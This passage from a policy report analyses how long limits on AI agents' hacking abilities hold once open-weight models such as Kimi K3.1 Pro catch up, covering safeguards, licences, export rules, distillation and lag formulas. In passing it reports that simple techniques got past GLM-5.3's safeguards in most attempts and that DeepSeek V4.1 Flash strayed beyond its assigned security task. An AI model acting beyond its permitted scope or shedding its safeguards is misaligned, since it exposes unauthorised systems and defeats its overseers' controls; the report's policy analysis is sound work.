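The cuts may also be fairly easy to reverse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so Moonshot filtered only the data used in the later stages, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs from the start. Whatever K3 had already learned about security is presumably still in the weights. To find out how lasting the cuts are, a tester would have to train K3.1 Pro on security tasks and see how quickly its score rose.

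Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It defends the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open-weight models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that AI hacking ability should spread gradually.

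The published scores only partly support the three-month claim. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 83% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. But both of those models were only about two months old when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so the scores can't confirm the three-month figure. They also don't account for limits on how people can use closed models. OpenAI blocks exploit writing in the public version of GPT-6 Astra, so for most people the practical alternative to K3.1 Pro is a closed model that refuses the task.

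As of early December, nobody outside Moonshot seems to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, although the weights have been available since 4 November. Outsiders have assessed its general work as an agent, and ITHome reports that Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, ranked it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. An outside security test could check the 81.0% figure but not the 90.5% figure, because only Moonshot has the uncut version.

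Even if Moonshot's cuts work well, people who want a model for hacking can use a rival's. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The five closed models did no better, but they included cheaper and older ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A Security did not test K3.1 Pro.

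### Choosing when to publish

Delaying the weights keeps users on the developer's service, where its checks still work, until the weights are released. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but if these were mainly refusals, users could remove them after downloading the model. The delay did not remove the model's ability to write exploits, since the published version later produced the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported.

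Waiting also gives outsiders time to test a model before the release becomes irreversible. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October, promised the weights by 4 November and met that deadline. A delay with a fixed end limits risk only if the developer is willing to change its plans when a test goes badly.

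Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models before release, because they can't rely on controls afterwards. A dangerous ability might be acceptable in a closed model with account checks and monitoring, but not in a downloadable one. However, they note that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specifically for open weights. Z.ai helped write their framework, so the company has at least publicly acknowledged that releasing open weights, as it usually does, calls for more caution.

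Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models, proposes a more gradual approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It would widen access in stages, each time choosing the most open option the evidence supports and using what it learns to decide the next step. A model that is too risky to publish now might be safe later, once defences have improved. The stages need to move quickly because knowledge gained from a model soon goes out of date.

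Thinking Machines asked mainly whether releasing its Inkling models, which are not among the most capable, would add significantly to the risk from existing open-weight models. Moonshot's comparison with closed models permits more, because closed models are usually ahead. But the stricter standard can also loosen over time. If each developer compares its model with the latest rival, every release may seem to add little risk, even though a year of releases adds a lot.

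Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, rather than developers, decide how models are released. These bodies would sort models into three tiers, with the most capable available only to vetted organisations and never as a public download. This would preserve control better than any measure taken after release, but every country with a developer able to build such a model would need to cooperate.

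### Licences

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro under its own licence instead of a standard open-source one, according to the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls K3's licence restrictive. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the K3.1 Pro licence lets people use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, with two conditions. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

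These conditions protect Moonshot's business and do little to restrict what agents may do. They could still affect safety indirectly, because Moonshot could use the separate agreement to require large hosts to screen customers or watch for attacks. It is unclear whether Moonshot has done so.

Licences work best on companies that are easy to identify and have something to lose in court. A large bank is unlikely to build its systems on a model it has no right to use. Someone who runs a copy in private can ignore the terms. A licence that banned autonomous hacking would therefore have little effect on the people most likely to do it.

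### Hosts and download sites

In practice, hosts can restrict use more effectively than licences can, at least for the largest models. Few people can afford to run K3 privately, so most who want to use it need a host, which can check accounts, block requests or ban customers much as a closed developer can. A host can also install the developer's recommended filters, which private users would probably leave out.

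But each host decides for itself how strict to be. Seven hosts offered K3 on the day its weights came out, so a customer banned by one could have moved to another within minutes. The most permissive host therefore sets the effective limit, unless it charges much more or runs the model badly. Users who rent accelerators or run a smaller model at home don't need a host.

A host's checks can also benefit customers who mean no harm. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned task in at least 4.5% of cases, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. An agent that strays like this during a legitimate security test might attack a system its user has no permission to touch. Only the host would be watching such a run, and it could in principle stop the agent.

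Download sites such as Hugging Face can take down a model's page. This would stop people who hadn't downloaded the model and didn't know where else to look, and it would remove the most convenient source of updates and instructions. But anyone with a copy could upload it somewhere else. K3's weights take up about 1.56 TB and would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so size is only a minor obstacle even for the largest models.

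A developer can no longer fully withdraw a faulty model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version by restoring the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but users would have had to choose to install it.

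### China's draft export rules

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese law could affect them more than any other country's. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those whose export the government bans or allows only with a licence.

The draft covers the weights of large models as well as their source code and key checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model comes under the rules if it meets any one of three conditions:

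- Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold. The largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. The second threshold covers more models, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples. K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, also meets it. A developer could avoid this threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but the top-ten condition might still apply.

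However, the draft makes it easy to publish weights. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that, according to the commerce ministry, AI technology released openly would qualify for automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. Technology that is already public would fall outside the rules. So would access through an API or an app, because the model itself stays in China. But a Chinese company would need an export licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, so it could be easier to publish the weights than to supply them to a single customer.

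The draft is stricter on hacking. It would prohibit exporting certain AI technology for generating and disguising malicious code, and restrict technology for finding security flaws. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ban covers technology that meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is very good at writing exploits would count. If it did, automatic licensing would presumably not help, because a prohibited technology can't get a licence.

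For now, these rules are proposals. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* reported in mid-November that the public consultation had ended, but still described the rules as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes them as a draft.

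Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including those already under way on that date. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this requirement applies to companies that license model weights for use abroad, and that the planned exemptions for open release don't apply until the final rules take effect.

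Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights almost three weeks after registration became compulsory, so the requirement did not stop the release. It is less clear whether Moonshot had to register. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases, but Akin considers the scope of the requirement unsettled.

If the final rules resemble the draft, they will probably leave most open-weight releases alone. They would mainly give officials a record of what companies publish and a procedure they could tighten later. They might also speed up some releases because, as ChinaTalk points out, companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The rules would not affect copies that people outside China already have.

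### American and European law

American pressure on Moonshot has focused on its hardware. In July, the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips to develop K3, and Chinese developers could also face US sanctions. Chip restrictions can make the next model slower or more expensive to train, but K3's weights work just as well whichever chips were used to train them.

The US government has been more hesitant to restrict the weights themselves. Toh and Jain cite a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor the risks and act if models became more capable. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion is a weak guide to what the agency would find today.

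Sanctions could have some effect through hosting companies. Z.ai's models are available on Amazon Web Services, for example, and American law could require Amazon to stop offering them. Companies that follow American law would then have to look for another model. Hosts in other countries could keep offering the models, and anyone with a private copy could keep running them.

The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest Chinese models exceed that threshold by a factor of about two, although they are far below China's own threshold. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and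 report serious incidents.

Developers can test open-weight models and reduce their risks before release much as they do with closed ones. Reporting incidents is harder, because the developer can't see how people use their copies and may learn of an attack only from the news. Protecting the weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them. The EU can press a developer that wants European customers, which might persuade the developer to filter its data or delay a release. The EU has much less influence over a developer with no business in Europe, and almost none over a person who has already downloaded the weights.

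### What each measure can and cannot stop

| Measure | Whom it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | People who use the model as published, if the refusals work | Anyone who retrains the model or downloads an altered copy |
| Filtered training data | People who lack the missing material or the means to train on it | Agents that look the material up, and skills that come with general programming ability |
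| Delayed weights | Everyone who needs their own copy, until the release | Any use after the release |
| Withheld weights | Everyone outside the developer's own service | Use of rival models, or of weights that someone steals |
| Licences | Companies that fear being sued | Private users who ignore the terms |
| Hosts | People who can't run the model themselves | Users who change hosts or rent their own accelerators |
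| Download sites | People who have no other source | Copies that people have already made |
| China's draft export rules | Chinese companies that transfer restricted models abroad without a licence | Most open releases, and copies already abroad |
| US chip controls and possible sanctions | Developers that need restricted chips, and hosts under American law | Foreign hosts and private copies |
| EU duties | Developers that want to do business in Europe | Changes that users make to their own copies |

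## What sets the length of the lag

Another developer has to build its own model to match a closed one, and in 2026 this has mostly taken months. Developers of open-weight models have less computing power than the leaders, which keeps them behind. They stay fairly close because methods spread and each level of ability costs less to reach over time. They can also train on the outputs of the leaders' models, though how much this helps is disputed.

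### Less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with little of it tests fewer ideas as well as training smaller models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalent machines.

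Computing power can't be the only thing that sets the lag, because Chinese developers have less of it and Kimi K3 still came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it was announced. One reason they do so well with less is that they have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves a larger share of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks as their models attract more customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity.

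### How a tenfold gap becomes a lag of months

A developer with less computing power reaches the same ability later, as it gets more chips and finds ways to do more with each one. Multiplying a developer's computing power by how efficiently it uses that power gives its effective compute. If a follower has 1/r of the leader's effective compute, and both grow by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

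ln(r) / ln(g) years.

Moonshot puts K3's efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier. Assuming computing power also doubles each year, effective compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5). A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would then be 17 months behind. If copying the leader's methods and learning from its outputs cut the gap to a factor of three, the lag would be about eight months, close to the longer estimates for 2026.

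The formula treats ability as depending only on effective compute, and Moonshot's figure is self-reported. Still, the formula shows why a large difference in resources can produce a fairly short lag. It also shows that if both sides become more efficient at the same rate, the follower reaches each level of ability sooner but doesn't fully catch up, because the leader has advanced by the same factor. Some advances even favour the leader. Epoch notes that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more computing power in larger training runs.

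### Copying methods

Developers learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs and from knowing that something works. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several companies had built reasoning models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, one of these models, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

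SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leader finds a new method and moves ahead, and others then work out what it did. By its count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to overtake the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the first model of the current era of agents. It concludes that the time halves in each era, but this depends on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it, about 30% less than the 8.5 months in the previous era.

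Even a developer that knew exactly how a new model worked would have to train its own. Epoch uses three months as an example of how long that takes, and the leader keeps improving during that time. This is probably the main reason lags are rarely as short as a few weeks. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* also describes commercial delays. Followers have to wait for exclusive deals to expire before they can buy what the leaders had and train on it.

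Leading developers also learn from the papers that open-weight developers publish, which limits how much copying narrows the gap. Another limit is that few researchers seem to carry secrets back to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025.

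### What distillation involves

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the replies and trains its own model to predict them. Replies that include the closed model's reasoning are the most useful. Developers of closed models usually hide that reasoning, so some distillers look for prompts that make the model output it.

Developers use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use, often through fake accounts. Lambert objects to the name "distillation attacks" because it could discredit the ordinary technique, but in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he agrees that stopping the abuse of APIs is important.

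### What the closed developers and the US government allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, over about six weeks in the spring. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank concerned with technological competition, points out that nobody has independently verified these counts.

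OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes another report, based on anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

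The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it makes development "significantly" faster, but they don't estimate by how much.

Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available by mid-June 2026, only about a month before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance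 uplift it gives*, thinks this was too little time for distillation from Fable 5 to have had any effect.

### Lambert's reply

Lambert accepts that distillation helps. He estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model noticeably. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much.

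His main argument is that distillation should account for less of the result as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. A teacher model's replies are useful as a model's first examples in a new field, but after that developers rely on reinforcement learning, where those replies can't replace the model's own attempts. Researchers who build open training datasets have also often got better results from a smaller teacher than from the strongest model.

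Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also doubts that losing access to closed models would slow Chinese developers much. Anthropic disagrees, arguing in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that these developers lack computing power and have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit commercially from restrictions on these rivals, and Lambert has long supported open models, so none of the three is neutral.

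### Has anyone measured the effect in months?

No published study seems to measure how many months distillation takes off the lag. Experiments measure test scores instead. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on replies from three closed models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3%. On MATH, a harder test, the model scored 12% to 16% after training on the replies and 11% after training on questions and answers alone. The benefit of the replies varied so much between the two tests that the results are weak evidence about a model like K3, which has roughly 900 times as many parameters.

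Epoch tentatively concludes from several such comparisons that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold, and by more for narrow skills. In the formula above, with g at 5, a threefold saving shortens the lag by about eight months, and a 1.5-fold saving shortens it by about three. The smaller saving seems more plausible if Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, but either would make a real difference to a lag of this length.

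Anthropic estimates that its new defences cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If Claude's outputs had been essential, the next Chinese models should have fallen further behind. Instead, K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags on record at its release. But if Moonshot switched to distilling GPT-6 Astra, as the anonymous sources claim, the short lag doesn't show that it could have kept up without distillation.

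K3 did much worse than the leading US models on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned from Claude in most fields but not in hacking, where Anthropic's classifiers block the replies. That would explain the gap. But Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score about three months later, when closed developers were still blocking exploit writing. Unless Moonshot found a way around those blocks, most of the improvement must have come from its own training.

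### Why developers give weights away

A developer that catches up shortens the open-weight lag only if it publishes its model's weights. Lambert thinks that most Chinese companies mainly want to build the best model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in the United States.

Publishing also makes up for a shortage of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, points out that other companies can serve the model on computers they have already paid for, while Moonshot keeps selling subscriptions and API access. The model can then reach far more people than Moonshot could serve itself. Chan thinks chip controls have made publishing more attractive but don't fully explain it.

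Larger companies can use a model to sell something else. @IT, reporting RedMonk's analysis, notes that Nvidia's open-weight models encourage people to buy its hardware, IBM's support its consulting and software business, and Alibaba's and Google's bring customers to their clouds. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business, so they have to recover the cost of training from a product that competitors can also sell. This may be why Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement.

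These incentives also affect how long users wait for the weights. Chinese developers usually publish them 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100 days.

### If the leaders stop training

Limits that closed developers set can change the lag. In the simplest case, every leading developer stops training better models while the followers continue. The time the followers need to catch up is the capability gap divided by their rate of progress.

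On the Epoch Capabilities Index, closed models rose from 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 163 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. If the leaders stop and followers 8 points behind keep up that pace, the followers catch up in a little over six months. If the leaders only slow down, the gap shrinks each year by the difference between the two rates.

| Gap in points | Followers' gain per year | Leaders' gain per year | Months to close |
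|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 15 | 7.5 | 12.8 |

SCSP puts K3 at 158, which gives the 5-point gap. The third row may be more realistic than the first, because followers have been gaining 15 points a year while they had leaders to copy. Once they have learned what the leaders know, they will have to find the next methods themselves, which takes more resources than copying. Qian also argues that a pause in the United States would not ease China's chip shortage.

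The calculation assumes that no leader breaks the pause. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, followers can copy the rivals, and the pause has little effect on the overall gap between open-weight and closed models. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepts a similar constraint between countries. He argues that if US companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

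### If the leaders withhold new models

Leaders could instead continue training but keep the results private. Followers would then have no new outputs to learn from and no public product to imitate. If this cut their progress from 15 points a year to 12 while the leaders continued at 15, an 8-point gap would grow to 11 points after a year. At the leaders' pace, the lag would grow from 6.4 months to 8.8.

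The fall to 12 is invented, and the real effect could be close to zero. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the blog Interconnected (not Lambert's similarly named blog), argues that restricting access to the best models would change little. It describes losing distillation as a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data. If smaller models are often better teachers, as Lambert reports, followers could also keep learning from the smaller models already on sale.

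Withholding a model works best if nobody learns what it can do. Rivals can learn from an announcement alone that an ability is achievable and worth pursuing. Even if the leaders give access only to selected customers, some outputs may leak. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that developers find it hard to stop rivals from buying conversations that other people have had with a model.

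Leaders also need to be able to afford to withhold a model, since it earns nothing from customers, although it can help its developer with research. Epoch thinks such help could eventually widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. Public measurements of the lag would miss this lead. Part of it already exists, because developers finish training well before release. OpenAI waited 218 days after completing GPT-4 to release it, according to SemiAnalysis.

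### If the leaders only block some uses

When a leader sells its model but blocks certain tasks, followers can still learn from its outputs on everything else and see what the model does well. Their progress should slow, if at all, only on the blocked tasks, where they have fewer examples to start from.

Some customers with legitimate work turn to open-weight models when closed models refuse to help. @IT reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's GLM for its defence. Such customers bring open-weight developers income, experience and reputation, and take revenue away from the leaders. Lambert expects competition from open weights to reduce closed developers' profits and make investors less willing to fund them, which would slow the leaders down.

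Limits on the leading models will shorten the lag noticeably only if the blocked uses attract many paying customers and the followers don't impose the same limits. The extra customers could slow a follower at first, since a developer short of chips has to choose between serving them and training its next model. Open weights ease that problem by letting other companies serve some of the customers, but those companies then collect much of the revenue.

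### Forces that could lengthen or shorten the lag

Chip controls could lengthen the lag considerably if they hold. In the earlier example, both sides doubled their computing power each year and a threefold gap meant a lag of eight months. If the followers' computing power grew by only 50% a year, the forward-looking lag would be ten months, and a year later it would be almost 13 months. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Followers can get round such controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and China may eventually make better chips itself. Epoch doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer run.

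The Chinese state backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. The whole fund would not pay for one of the data centres that American developers will soon have, which each cost tens of billions of dollars, but it could help a start-up survive while giving away its main product. In July, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, which makes an early reversal of that policy less likely.

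Open-weight developers also learn from each other. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which reduce the computation needed to process long texts. By mid-2026, K3 used a related design, and Alibaba and Nvidia had adopted similar ones. Developers can also train their models on data generated by open-weight models, so they need closed models less as open-weight ones improve. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of Inkling, which was legal, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude would have forbidden using their output this way.

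### Are open releases growing or shrinking?

Companies have moved both towards and away from open weights. Meta, which did much to popularise open weights with Llama, kept its Muse Spark model closed. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed and seemed to be turning towards closed releases in early 2026, but in July it announced that it would publish the weights of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In the autumn, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral released those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

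RedMonk classes 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form, but a single count can't show a trend. Developers seem to be publishing larger and more capable models than a year ago, but the licence terms are getting stricter. Moonshot tightened its licence between K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model while offering a much smaller one under a permissive licence.

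The shortest lags depend on very few companies. In early December, by Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind the closed models as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, the open-weight lag could grow by months even if Chinese developers as a group were catching up.

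## How long a limit holds

The binding time of a limit on agents is roughly the sum of three waits:

B = L + A + W

L is the lag for the restricted ability, A is the further wait until the people in question can afford to run the open-weight model, and W is the time they need to put it to work. Any delay before the developer imposes the limit must be subtracted from the sum. The sum slightly overestimates how long the limit holds against people who prepare, since they can build and test a scaffold with an older model while they wait for a better one.

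### The three terms

L should be the lag for the ability the developer restricts, which can differ a lot from the lag on a general index. For long security tasks, AISI's range of four to seven months is reasonable, and Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months falls inside it. For other work that resembles private tests more than public ones, eight to ten months would be safer.

A is zero for anyone who can already pay. For everyone else, it depends on how fast costs fall. If a job costs c, a person can spend b, and costs fall by a factor of f each year, then

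A = ln(c/b) / ln(f) years.

Suppose the job costs $2,000 and the person has $200. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, so the person would have to wait 12 to 17 months. If prices fell by 40% a year, which is Zhu's much slower estimate, the wait would be four and a half years. The disagreement about prices matters a great deal for people on small budgets but not for a government.

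Reliability also affects A. If Kimi K3 succeeds in 10% of its runs on "The Last Ones", a 90% chance of at least one success costs roughly $2,000. If it succeeds in 60% of runs, three runs are enough and cost about $300. A barely capable model may therefore end a limit only for people who can afford many failed runs.

W is the hardest term to measure because it depends on the user's skill and on what counts as working. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 show how short it can be for experts. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit. The exploit took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40. Removing safeguards adds little to W. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues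 (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers have found much the same with other open-weight models.

Large organisations take longer to adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that a hospital can't change how it works in a week, the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics. A hospital has to test new software and train staff while keeping its old systems running.

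### A state, a company and a home user

The table applies the formula to a limit on long security tasks. All figures are in months. The lag figure comes from AISI, and the times needed to put a model to use are assumptions.

| User | Lag (L) | Until affordable (A) | Until in use (W) | Binding time (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4–7 | 0 | 0–1 | 4–8 |
| Company | 4–7 | 0 | 1–6 | 5–13 |
| Person with one graphics card | 4–7 | 6–7 | 0–3 | 10–17 |

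A state can buy servers in advance and has specialists to set up the model, so it waits for little except the weights. But states and other sophisticated groups may try to steal a leading developer's weights, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If a state succeeds, the limit could bind it only for as long as the theft takes. A state could also shorten the wait if its own companies build comparable models and share them with it privately.

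A company can afford to pay a provider to host an open-weight model from the day it is released. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, cloud providers and larger companies would probably be the first to offer K3 at scale. Most of a company's delay in adopting a model comes from legal checks and from fitting it into existing systems. A small security firm that already uses open-weight models might need a month, while a bank might need six months and then decide not to use the model.

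A person with one graphics card has to wait until someone fits the ability into a much smaller model. In September 2026, the best models for a single GPU were roughly 10 to 14 months behind closed ones. If the general lag is four to seven months, the smaller hardware adds six or seven months. These figures come from a general index, and long security tasks use more memory than most tests, so the wait for those tasks could be longer.

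That extra wait applies only to people who insist on running the model at home. If they let a host see the traffic, A falls to zero for a job costing a few hundred dollars, and the binding time drops to between four and ten months.

### Fixed and moving limits

A fixed limit forbids one level of ability. For example, a developer might block its agents from carrying out a complete attack on a small company network. The rule can stay in force for years, but it stops preventing such attacks once attackers can use an open-weight model instead.

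A moving limit always covers the last few months of progress. The developer might give only vetted customers each new model's full abilities, then open them to everyone when downloadable models catch up. Each ability eventually becomes available elsewhere, but by then the developer's models have gained new ones, so the limit as a whole never expires.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lag equals seven points. The timeline below starts with the best closed model at 160 points and keeps both the rate and the lag constant. The fixed limit blocks an ability that first appears at 160 points. A simplifying assumption is that users can afford open-weight models and start using them immediately.

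| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Fixed limit | Moving limit withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | Holds | 153 to 160 |
| 3 | 163.5 | 156.5 | Holds | 156.5 to 163.5 |
| 6 | 167 | 160 | Has ended | 160 to 167 |
| 12 | 174 | 167 | Has ended | 167 to 174 |
| 18 | 181 | 174 | Has ended | 174 to 181 |

The fixed limit ends after six months. The moving limit still withholds seven points after 18 months, but it no longer withholds any of the abilities it withheld at the start. An ability that first appears at 167 points, in month 6, stays unavailable until month 12.

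The moving limit withholds more from those who are further behind. Someone who runs models at home and is a year behind misses the last 14 points, while a state that is four months behind misses fewer than five.

A developer may also hold back each ability for a set period without tracking open-weight models. If some people can switch to an open-weight model after six months, a three-month hold ends before they can switch, and a nine-month hold has no effect on them in its last three months. The limit on each ability therefore binds for the holding period or the binding time, whichever is shorter.

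If a new ability worth restricting appears every three months and each restriction binds for six, about two restrictions bind at any time. To keep this up, the developer has to test every new model carefully enough to notice such abilities before customers do. It also has to keep improving its models, or the open-weight ones will catch up and the moving limit will end as a fixed one does.

OpenAI's security rules in November 2026 worked partly like a moving limit. The company planned to relax refusals for more customers on a version of the older GPT-6 Astra than on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a fixed limit because it applied to one model.

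### The access effect and the performance effect

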